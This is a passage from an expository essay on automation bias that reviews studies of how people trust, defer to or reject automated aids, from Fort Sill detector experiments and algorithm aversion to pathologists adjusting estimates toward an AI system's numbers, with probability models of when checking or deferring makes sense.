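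The wrong verdicts probably misled people, although some photographs may have been hard for both the detector and the students. It is less clear that the students trusted the detector too much overall. If these error rates applied to the group with the 90% detector, its members made errors on about 14% of the photographs (0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 13%). Copying the detector every time would have reduced that to 10%. Trusting it more would therefore have helped them, even though their errors on its wrong verdicts look like overtrust.

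### The perfect automation schema

In other Fort Sill experiments, the students answered first and then saw the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen photographs. Of the students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the students who chose their own decisions wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

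*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students, some of whom had human aids. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but when choosing, they were more likely to reject a better automated aid than a better human one.

To explain this contradiction, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines do not make mistakes. People know that humans make mistakes, so one more does little to change their trust in a person. A mistake by a machine violates their expectation and suggests that the machine is faulty. Trust in a machine should therefore start high and fall sharply after a visible error.

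Trust in a machine can fall steeply after a single error. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine works perfectly and a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time. They expect it to be right 95% of the time (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). After one clear error, they must conclude that it is faulty, and their estimate drops to 50%. If the machine is actually right 90% of the time, they trusted it slightly too much before the error and far too little afterwards. Someone who had expected occasional mistakes would barely have lowered their estimate.

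Some errors are likely to reduce trust more than others. Madhavan describes earlier research in which people lost trust in an aid after it missed targets that they had easily spotted themselves, even if it was more accurate than they were overall. People can easily see such mistakes and may take them as a sign that the aid lacks basic competence.

Students also had reasons other than lost trust for relying on themselves. In one experiment, 24 of 55 students with a human aid wrote that they felt a moral obligation to do so, compared with 9 of 54 students with an automated aid. One thought it fairer for the reward to depend on their own performance. This motive would have made students reject human aids more often than automated ones, so it cannot explain why they rejected automated aids more often. But because it influenced some students, the coupon choice measured more than trust.

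Dzindolet's group followed these experiments with three more, in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). The students again considered the detector trustworthy and reliable at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. For example, a contrast detector can mistake a human-shaped shadow for a soldier. Students who had such an explanation trusted the detector and relied on it more.

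The schema can account for this, because an error with a known and limited cause is no longer a sign that the whole machine is faulty. But the explanation also raised trust when the detector did not deserve it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the students had learned that the detector made twice as many errors as they did. Explaining why a machine fails can therefore reassure people without helping them tell when it has failed.

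### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

The belief that machines do not err can lead to both automation bias and its apparent opposite, algorithm aversion. It leads people to follow a machine without checking while its mistakes are rare or hidden, and to reject it once they see a mistake. Pilots and doctors may work for months without discovering an error in their aid, whereas participants in forecasting experiments often learn the right answer within minutes. This may explain why studies of working professionals often report too much reliance and forecasting experiments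 too little.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reported a seemingly conflicting result. Lay people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Timing explains much of the apparent conflict, since these participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the schema predicts high trust at that stage. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

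People often prefer human advice on matters they regard as subjective, such as dating, even before any machine has made a mistake. They also care about who has the final say, so they could welcome a machine's advice but object to letting it decide. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, studied decisions about hiring and bonuses and found less trust in fully automated decisions. People trusted joint support from a human and a machine about as much as support from humans alone.

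Kares also tested a breach of trust by showing some participants a shortlist made up mostly of men. They judged it no differently whether the support came from a person or a machine. If people forgive humans more readily than machines, they should have judged the machine more harshly. However, an unfair shortlist is not a simple factual error, and people may expect machines to be perfectly accurate without expecting them to be perfectly fair.

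Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that recent research has contradicted the schema more generally. One likely reason is the choice of human adviser. Dzindolet's students compared a machine with a fellow student, but people may trust a human expert more than a machine from the start. High trust in a machine may partly reflect low expectations of the human it is compared with. Rieger and colleagues therefore described the adviser in a simulated X-ray task as an AI system, an expert or a novice.

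### Do these beliefs cause the errors?

Even if people expect too much of machines, that expectation may not cause automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick argued that such beliefs matter less when other information takes effort to obtain. This is perhaps because trust in the machine affects how people weigh contrary evidence once they see it, but many never see it if they have to look for it.

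Skitka's flying experiment raises a further difficulty for this view. All the students with the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges and other instruments were accurate, and only 3 of 40 described the aid as completely reliable. They had no stated reason to believe the aid over a gauge, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They may have trusted the gauge but not their own reading of it, especially while steering with a joystick. If so, part of the problem was too little confidence in themselves, which their estimates of the aid's accuracy would not have shown.

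What people say about a machine is also a poor guide to how they use it. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision-making game with help from an intelligent assistant. Those who said they were more familiar with the task reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. Dzindolet's students showed a similar mismatch, so a weak link between stated beliefs and errors does not rule out trust as a cause. But the claim is then hard to test, because a researcher who discounts what people say has only their behaviour to go on.

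Jovchevski and colleagues defend the overtrust account with cases in which people had already worked out an answer themselves. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, some pathologists correctly estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then changed their answer to match wrong advice from an AI system. Changing it could not have saved them the effort of making the estimate, because they had already made it. They may have been unsure of their first answer and reasonably deferred to a system that had served them well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a system matches what the system can do, regardless of how confident the person is.

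Under this reply, the term "overtrust" still applies, but it explains less. If relying on a system more than its abilities justify counts as overtrust, then overtrust can't also be what explains that reliance. It can explain errors only if trust is an attitude separate from reliance, as it is for Lee and See. In that case, a pathologist's doubts about the first estimate do matter, because they could explain the change of mind without any inflated belief about machines.

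## The view that much of the effect is sensible, or is not about machines

A pathologist who drops a correct estimate in favour of an AI system's wrong one has made an error, but may not have decided badly. If the system is usually right when the two disagree, deferring to it prevents more errors than it causes. Some sceptics therefore argue that much of what researchers count as automation bias is a reasonable use of limited attention and knowledge. Others suspect that people would follow a human adviser just as readily, or that people defer because of orders, workload or fear of blame, whatever they think of the machine.

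### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an aid is right with probability r, and a person can either accept its output or check it first. The check costs c in time, effort or attention taken from other tasks. If the aid is wrong, the check finds the mistake with probability d, which avoids a loss of L. A check is useful only when the aid is wrong and the check reveals it, and this happens with probability (1 − r) × d. On average a check therefore saves (1 − r) × d × L, and it pays when

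(1 − r) × d × L > c

Skitka's aid was right about 94% of the time. If a glance at the gauge always reveals the aid's mistakes (d = 1), checking is worthwhile only when an uncaught mistake is at least 17 times as bad as the effort of a glance. For an aid that is right 99.9% of the time, the mistake would have to be 1,000 times as bad.

A check is worth less if it often misses mistakes. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 46% of students with faulty alerts missed the dangerous drug even after opening the page that identified it. If checks in general failed that often, d would be 0.54, and with r at 0.94, checking would be worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake were at least about 31 times the effort of a check. Difficult verification therefore discourages checking because it both raises c and lowers d.

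The condition also leaves out the chance that a check leads someone to reject good advice. Suppose this happens in 5% of the cases where the aid is right, and that the loss is again L. With r at 0.94, each check then does average harm of 0.047L, which cancels most of the 0.06L that someone who caught every error would gain. With d at 0.54, the gain is 0.032L, which is less than the harm, so people would do better not to check even if checking took no time or effort.

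Some of the errors in the experiments are easier to excuse on this reasoning than others. With so little at stake, Skitka's students may have had no good reason to verify each instruction. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message in the 1998 study are harder to excuse. Even if such messages were right 999 times in 1,000, checking the other fire indicators would be worthwhile as long as needlessly shutting down an engine is worse than making 1,000 checks, which it surely is.

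People also have to use the right value of r. An aid can be very reliable on average but poor on unusual cases, and someone who goes by the average will skip the most valuable checks.

### How much monitoring is enough

This reasoning is harder to apply to monitoring, where a person must decide how often to look at each of several displays. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can demonstrate complacency without first working out how an ideal observer would behave. People can look at only one display at a time, so even someone following the best schedule will miss some events. Suppose the best schedule includes a look at a certain gauge every 30 seconds, and each fault shows there for only ten seconds. Someone who follows the schedule will miss two-thirds of these faults. To call a person complacent, a researcher has to show that they looked less often than the schedule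 required, and a count of missed faults cannot show this.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame that the word implies. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes them as writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". It also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, to drop the label and ask how people perceive and tolerate risk. This would separate operators who underestimate the chance of a failure from those who know the chance and accept it. Better information might help the first group but would do little for the second.

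*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation in which one of the tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so that participants in earlier experiments could be compared with an ideal monitor. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which might suggest complacency, but their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

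The model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Under the condition for a single check, however, people should check a more reliable aid less. The same person can therefore be complacent by one reasonable standard and not by the other, which makes Moray and Inagaki's requirement harder to meet.

Their critique applies mainly to omission errors. When an aid gives a wrong instruction, the alert shows when to look and often where, so a researcher doesn't need to work out an ideal schedule for checking before asking why the person didn't look.

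### Siding with the aid after a disagreement

Someone who has checked and reached a different answer may still have good reason to defer. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. The aid is right with probability r, the person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They can disagree because the aid is right and the person wrong, which has probability r(1 − p), or because the person is right and the aid wrong, which has probability p(1 − r). One of them must be right, so

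P(aid right, given a disagreement) = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

With r = 0.9 and p = 0.7, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. In 100 such questions the two would disagree on 34, and the aid would be right on 27 of those.

A person who always deferred to the aid would answer 90 questions correctly instead of 70. On the questions the aid got wrong, they would change all seven of their right answers to wrong ones, so their switching rate after wrong advice would be 100%. That measure therefore gives the worst possible score to someone following the best policy available to a person with no other information. This is a serious problem for any study that reports switches after wrong advice without reporting how accurate the person and the aid were.

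If the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, the figure of 0.79 changes, but across all their disagreements the aid is still right more often whenever r is greater than p. The assumption of even odds matters more. Engine fires, for example, are rare. When the aid reports a fire and the person sees none, the odds that there really is one are

prior odds × r / (1 − r) × (1 − p) / p

With the same accuracies as before, the last two factors multiply to about 3.9. If the prior odds are even, the chance of a real fire is again 79%. But if only one in 1,000 such moments involves a real fire, the chance falls to about 0.4%, even though the aid is still the more accurate of the two.

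A pilot might sensibly act on a fire warning that is probably false, because ignoring a real fire could be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a mere preference for action over inaction.

The relevant p is also the person's accuracy on the case in front of them. Someone who is right about 70% of difficult images may be right 99% of the time when reading a clear gauge. If that person disagrees with an aid that is 90% accurate, and the prior odds are even, the chance that the aid is right falls to about 8%. Deferring is reasonable for people who are unsure with good reason, which may describe the pathologists better than the pilots.

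Deferring to machines makes more sense as they improve. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that it was right on 83% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If the system's errors and the doctors' errors were independent, the system would be right in about 90% of the complex cases where only one of the two was. A generalist who routinely overruled it on such cases would usually be wrong.

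However, the study did not measure deference. The doctors and the system worked separately, so it is unknown whether doctors who saw the system's diagnoses would follow them too much or too little, or recognise the wrong ones. The formula for yes-or-no questions also does not settle what to do in a given disagreement, because a diagnosis has many possible answers and both the doctor and the system can be wrong.

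The gap between r and p may also differ in practice. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison left out the specialists who usually handle such cases, and their p would presumably be higher. A planned hospital study will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions, which will improve the estimates of r and p. To learn about deference, researchers would also have to show doctors the system's answers, including wrong ones.

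### People follow human advice too

None of the calculations above depends on the adviser being a machine. If it makes sense to skip a check on an aid that is right 94% of the time, it makes equal sense with a colleague who is right as often. Skitka's experiment, the engine-fire simulation, the 1998 study of pilots and the prescribing experiment all lacked a human adviser for comparison, so everything they measured could be people's ordinary tendency to follow advice.

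Judges' use of sentencing guidelines is a real example of this. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. This closely resembles a commission error, since a judge could in principle have redone the calculation, but the guidelines are a much simpler tool than a predictive algorithm, and courts were using them decades before they used such algorithms.

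People can also become less careful without any adviser. In May 2015, a train narrowly missed a team of British railway workers near Bessacarr in Doncaster. According to Aerossurance, they had earlier walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could safely do the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. Parasuraman and Manzey's loop, in which trouble-free experience reduces attention, seems to describe this well, although no machine was advising the workers.

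It is less clear whether a human helper would have increased errors as much as the automation did in these experiments. Social loafing slightly more than doubled errors in Harkins and Szymanski's experiment, whereas Skitka's students missed about 14 times as many unannounced events with the aid as without it. But a colleague as reliable as Skitka's aid would give people much more reason to stop looking than two other people watching the same screen would.

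The machine may still have made a difference in studies that lacked a control. Only studies that vary the adviser's identity, including one set in a nuclear crisis, can help settle whether it did.

Even if people accepted wrong advice from humans as often as from machines, the errors would remain. A hospital whose doctors accept wrong alerts has a safety problem whether or not they would also accept wrong advice from a colleague. Automation may also make the problem larger, because one faulty program can give the same wrong advice to thousands of people, while human advisers are more likely to make different mistakes.

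### Orders, workload and blame

People sometimes defer to a machine because their organisation has made it difficult to do anything else. The US Army's Patriot missile system is a common example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for threats and shot them down, killing three aircrew. Patriot can identify and engage targets automatically, but CSET notes that in some of that year's incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

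The Army had encouraged Patriot operators to defer to the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics also said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

An incoming missile makes c in the condition for checking enormous, because an operator who pauses to verify it may be killed. Firing quickly by default can therefore be sensible against missiles. It is much less suitable when the operator must identify aircraft in a sky that also contains friendly ones, where the prior odds of a threat are lower.

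However, it is unclear whether the Patriot operators deferred to the system because of orders or misplaced trust. According to CSET, doctrine, drills and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had taught them to trust the system without question, so the Army may have made them defer partly by building that trust. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators had seen that some of the displays were incorrect, which gave them a reason to doubt the classification. They may have believed it anyway or done what they had practised.

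CSET contrasts Patriot with Aegis, a similar system on US Navy ships. The Navy involves several sailors in identifying a target, and its training and doctrine favour their decisions over the system's. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

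This was the reverse of automation bias, since the passengers would have lived if the crew had believed the machine. It also shows that people can believe human reports over contrary evidence on a display. If stress and expectation can make a crew misread a correct display, they can presumably also make a crew miss signs that a display is wrong. An accident in which people followed a machine is therefore weak evidence that they trusted it too much.

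The contrast between the two services is only suggestive. The shootdowns were 15 years apart and involved different threats, and CSET chose them because they ended badly. CSET also illustrates the Navy's caution about its equipment partly with a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so the manual cannot show what that crew had learned.

Bail decisions provide better evidence, because researchers can compare many cases before and after a change in the rules. Albright studied Kentucky, where judges already received an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for release from jail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, and high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation, served as a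 comparison group.

After the change, lenient decisions increased by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. This figure is an upper bound on the effect of the recommendations, because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had not been doing. Albright estimates that judges had already used the predictions in about 80% of cases, and puts the effect of the recommendations at 30–40% for cases near the border between moderate and high risk.

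Albright argues that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges personally. In a simplified version of the argument, a judge thinks a defendant has a probability q of misconduct, expects blame B if it happens, and sees a harm D in setting bail that may keep the defendant in jail. The judge is lenient when q × B is less than D. If q is 0.2, B is 10 and D is 1.5, the expected blame is 2 and the judge sets bail. If a recommendation shifts some of the blame to whoever designed it, so that B falls to 6, the expected blame is 1.2 and the judge is lenient. The decision changes even though the judge's opinions of the defendant and the algorithm stay the same.

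One of Albright's checks supports this interpretation. In misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, the prediction gave judges no information they did not already have, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. A change in beliefs about risk can hardly explain this rise. Judges may have been protecting themselves from blame, or they may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, as they might with any official guidance. Either way, the result shows that a recommendation can influence judges, but it does not measure automation bias, because Albright's comparison does not show which lenient decisions were mistakes.

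Interviews also suggest that judges use these tools for their own purposes. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage conflicting institutional pressures. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, judges largely ignored a sentencing tool. In a Montreal AI Ethics Institute article, a researcher who interviewed them explains that they most often said it was not helpful, partly because public pressure had led the state's sentencing commission to remove the risk scores from what judges saw. If judges favoured advice simply because a machine gave it, they should have paid more attention to this tool.

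### Errors that are harder to excuse

Researchers who defend the idea of automation bias can accept that some skipped checks are sensible and that some deference is not about trust. Their claim is about how people behave over many cases, judged against evidence they could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues, whose definition requires such evidence, also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They thereby concede much of the argument about institutions, but their definition still covers errors by people who had both the evidence and the time to use it.

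Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "bias". Jovchevski and colleagues describe a functional view in philosophy, on which biases are assumptions that help people cope with uncertainty and are not necessarily bad. A sensible habit of trusting alerts can still be a bias on this view. They contrast it with a norm-theoretic view, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. By that definition, a habit that serves a person as well as any available alternative would not be a bias, even though it sometimes leads to errors.

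Some errors seem to count as bias even on the stricter view. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right. Once a student had read the gauge, the aid was more likely to be right than the student's reading only if the student misread gauges more than about 6% of the time. A few students may have been that unsure of their reading, but this probably doesn't explain why students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. More plausibly, many of them never looked at the gauges, which low stakes might justify.

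The pilots in the 1998 study do not have that excuse. They provided the standard that Moray and Inagaki demand when they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough, and virtually all of them had fallen short of it.

Time pressure cannot explain the British Post Office scandal either. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. It might have been reasonable to believe the system when one branch reported an unexplained shortfall, but as the accusations multiplied, a common fault in the software became a much better explanation than hundreds of separate thefts. CSET treats the case as automation bias, but also quotes a researcher who calls it a "gross failure of management". Both descriptions can be true, because managers who had reason to suspect the software could have ordered an investigation.

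## Do people follow the machine after noticing evidence against it?

People may ignore a gauge that contradicts an alarm because they want to save effort or because they trust machines too much. If they are saving effort, they should stop following the alarm once they have read the gauge, since they have nothing left to check. If they trust machines over other sources, some of them should still follow the alarm after reading the gauge.

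The answer also affects what might prevent these errors. Making a gauge more prominent helps only people who would act on its reading. Skitka thought that if people noticed contrary evidence and discounted it, it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to devise remedies.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by whether the person consulted accessible evidence against the machine before following it. Evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with their best effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. Evidence that takes unreasonable time or work to find does not count.

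They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as a kind of deference, in which a person treats another's judgement as more credible than their own "simply because it comes from that agent". Even a clear case of someone reading a gauge and ignoring it would not establish deference in this sense. They may have followed the machine because it is usually right, or because any second opinion would have made them doubt themselves.

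People can also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, which fits neither form well. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey, who proposed the model of self-reinforcing inattention, found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give the machine's advice too much weight or neglect the information they have looked at.

### Three scenarios with nothing to look up

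Skitka designed three studies to distinguish between two hypotheses. The first, which she called short-circuited analysis, was that people act on the machine's advice before looking at anything else. The second was that they look at the other information and discount it. She described situations in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and gave both equal prominence.

In one study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Once the students had shown that they understood both recommendations, they made 18 decisions about which engine to turn off. Each decision came with a statement of how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the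 same three figures) and whether an airport was near. (Skitka's report gives the highest figure as 99% in some places.)

Another 69 students imagined driving a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. A further 61 imagined supervising a nuclear reactor with a similar disagreement, where reliability was 90% or 80%. In all three studies, following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. Since the computer and gauges were equally reliable overall, a group with no preference should average zero.

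| Scenario | Students | Average score | Standard deviation | Choices that followed the computer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 50.5% (46–55%) |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 49.5% (43–56%) |
| Reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 52% (44–60%) |

The last column converts Skitka's averages into percentages. None of the averages differed significantly from zero, and the intervals rule out a large general preference for the computer, though not a small one. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors mostly fail to look at other information, rather than looking at it and discounting it.

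Comparing these results with her flying experiment strengthens this conclusion. The students in that experiment also knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid, yet they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. In the scenarios, where nobody had to find or read a gauge, students generally chose the more reliable source. But they also had no joystick to operate and no other events to monitor, so the prominence of the gauges was not the only difference between the two tasks.

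The studies are a limited test of overtrust because the researchers told students exactly how reliable the computer was. Someone who normally assumes computers are right 95% of the time can hardly act on that assumption after reading that this one is right 80% of the time. The students may not have tended to overtrust computers, or the stated figures may have corrected that tendency. In ordinary work, few alarms come with an accurate error rate for the case at hand.

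The scenarios compared a computer that interprets information with instruments that display it. Since the instruments are also machines, this comparison could not test for a preference for machines over people.

### Individual differences and the preference for action

An average of zero could result from two groups with opposite preferences. In the aircraft scenario, the scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, and Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically favour automated information while others favour gauges.

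A less dramatic possibility is that many students differed only in how they broke ties, when neither choice was a mistake. The computer and the gauges were equally reliable in six of the 18 decisions. In the other twelve, each was the more reliable source six times, so a student who always followed the more reliable source would score zero on those twelve. If that student chose the computer in all six ties, the overall score would be 6/18, or 0.33. Choosing the gauges in all six would give −0.33, and the two peaks are at exactly these scores.

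Skitka also looked for personality traits that might explain the differences. In the aircraft scenario, students who followed the computer more often were somewhat more closed-minded. In the car scenario they were somewhat less tolerant of ambiguity, and in the reactor scenario somewhat fonder of order. The correlations were all about 0.26, but no trait predicted the choices in more than one study. With so many traits tested, a few correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

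In the car and reactor scenarios, much of the variation in scores came from students preferring action to inaction. For half of the students in each study, the computer recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor while the gauges showed no problem. For the other half, it was the other way around. The average score in the reactor scenario was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, which means students followed whichever source favored a shutdown about 68% of the time. The difference between the two groups accounts for about a third of the variation in their scores.

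The preference depended on the risks. Drivers favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. Reactor supervisors favoured a shutdown more strongly when failing to act could release radioactivity.

Skitka calls this an action bias, but some of it may be sensible caution. Suppose the computer, which is right 80% of the time, reports overheating, while the gauges, which are right 90% of the time, show none. If overheating had a 50% chance beforehand and the two sources err independently, the odds of overheating are (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.44, a probability of 31%. Cutting power to thousands of homes for a few hours may be better than accepting a 31% chance of a radioactive release, even though the gauges are probably right. If overheating is rare, as it should be, the probability is much lower and a shutdown is harder to justify.

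A preference for action could also explain some errors that researchers have attributed to the machine. The aid in Skitka's flying experiment always recommended doing something, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed. The false fire message in the 1998 study of pilots also called for action. But this preference cannot explain omission errors, because those are failures to act.

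### Pathologists who changed their answers

The pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main example of strong automation bias seems to contradict Skitka's conclusion. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experts, nearly all practising pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. They first made the estimates alone. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate for each. In each session, they had a limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images.

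The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the experts followed AI advice that contradicted their earlier answer. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes as a share of all aided estimates. The switching rate would be higher because it counts only cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. They still describe the experts as largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their own judgement, whether or not the advice was correct. The experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

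Time pressure did not change how often the harmful changes occurred, with 19 in each condition. It may have made them worse, because the experts' average error in these cases was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But errors varied so widely that chance could easily have produced this gap, which is less than one and a half times its standard error even if the cases were independent.

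The two-week gap is a bigger reason to doubt that these cases show strong automation bias. The researchers included it so that the experts would not just repeat answers they remembered. When the experts saw the AI's estimate, many may not have known that it differed from their own earlier answer. They had to judge the image again, and relying on the AI could save them some of that work. Saved effort could therefore explain the changes, which it could not if the experts had just completed their own estimates.

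Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week could easily estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. If the true figure is 30% and the AI's estimate is 20%, the study would count that change as harmful. A group that estimated the percentages twice without help would have shown how often such changes happen.

### How strongly the AI's number pulled

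*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same experiment using the whole range of estimates instead of only those that crossed 25%. It interprets the results partly as anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. Anchoring does not require trust, since even irrelevant numbers influenced people's estimates in classic experiments by Tversky and Kahneman.

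Apart from a constant, the statistical model that best fitted the experts' answers was

aided estimate ≈ 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The AI's number appeared to matter almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgement. Under time pressure, their weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because the expert and the AI were estimating the same thing. Suppose the true figure is 40%, an expert first guesses 28% and the AI's estimate is 39%. If the expert then looks more carefully and answers 38%, the model counts much of the improvement as the AI's influence, even if the expert ignored the AI's estimate. The analysis includes the caveat that such weights are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser share information.

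Its other measure of reliance has a similar weakness. It divides the distance an expert's estimate moved, in either direction, by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. An expert who goes from 30% to 20% when the AI's estimate is 40% has moved away from the advice but still scores 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33. Random changes between the sessions therefore raise the average score, which was 0.51.

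The experts still moved their answers toward the AI's estimate when it was less accurate than their own earlier one, though to a lesser extent. This is harder to explain by a second look at the image, since looking more carefully should not bring someone closer to a worse answer. It suggests that the AI influenced them. They also had some means of spotting its mistakes, because the screen marked the cells it had detected.

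### Students who opened the right page

In the prescribing experiment, the contrary evidence was on a page in a drug reference, and the software recorded whether students opened it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also gives a baseline for commission errors, which Skitka's flying experiment lacked. In the simpler cases without alerts, 3% of students left out a certain safe drug. When a false alarm warned against such a drug, 69% left it out. That is an increase of 65.8 percentage points, or roughly twentyfold, although Jovchevski and colleagues call it a 65.8% increase.

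This experiment has been used to illustrate weak automation bias, and the logs of which pages students opened support that reading for omission errors, where students missed a dangerous drug. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students opened the page on the dangerous drug in 47% of cases without alerts, but in only 15% when the system was faulty. They missed the drug 185 times with the faulty system, and in all but 17 of those cases (over 90%) they had not opened the page that identified it.

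Students who did open the page had a higher miss rate with the faulty system than without alerts, but the rate with the faulty system is based on only 37 cases, too few to rule out chance.

When the alert was a false alarm, however, about 46% of the students who opened the relevant page still left out the safe drug, compared with the 3–12% who left out a safe drug when there was no alert. Opening the page did not undo most of the alert's effect for these students, which is hard to explain if people err only because they never check the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because students who chose to open the page may have differed from the rest, for example by finding the alert unusually plausible.

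Even so, a student who opened the page had not necessarily noticed the contradiction. One line on a page can show that a drug is dangerous, but the evidence that an alarm is false is usually that the page doesn't mention the problem. Some students who overruled false alarms gave this reason, writing that the drug information listed no such interaction. To be sure of that, they had to read everything relevant on the page. Students who read only part of it could have kept believing the alarm without noticing that the reference contradicted it.

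Students may also have followed the alarm out of caution. Following it meant withholding a drug, which a student might reasonably see as less dangerous than giving a harmful one. The students had instructions to believe the reference, but one who was unsure of having read it correctly could still have preferred to withhold the drug.

Manzey and his colleagues found related errors in research on automated decision aids outside medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites two of their studies, from 2010 and 2012, in which some people followed wrong recommendations even though they had checked all the information needed to reject them. Other work by the group, from 2008, linked commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, to checking less information. These studies suggest that checking less causes some errors but doesn't explain all of them.

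Researchers call the remaining cases "looking but not seeing". This may be similar to saving effort, since a person can open every display without trying hard to understand it. The pilots' phantom memories in the 1998 study may be another example.

### Does low confidence make deference rational?

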